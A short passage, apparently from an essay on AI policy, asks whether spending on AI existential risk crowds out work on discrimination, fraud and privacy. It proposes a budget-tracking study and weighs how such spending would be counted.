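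There is even less evidence about staff. The engineers Anthropic moved to safety work in 2026 had been improving its models, so the move took staff from capability research. But the company could have assigned them to reducing bias or fraud instead.

A better test would track budgets and job titles at regulators, funders and AI companies over several years, to see whether spending on discrimination, fraud and privacy fell, or grew more slowly, where spending on existential risk rose fastest. Researchers would need to allow for differences in total budgets, because an organisation that doubles its safety budget can spend more on everything. They would also have to decide how to count an auditor who tests the same model for discrimination and for hacking ability. If they put the whole salary under existential risk, spending on present harms would appear to fall even though the auditor was still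 working on them.
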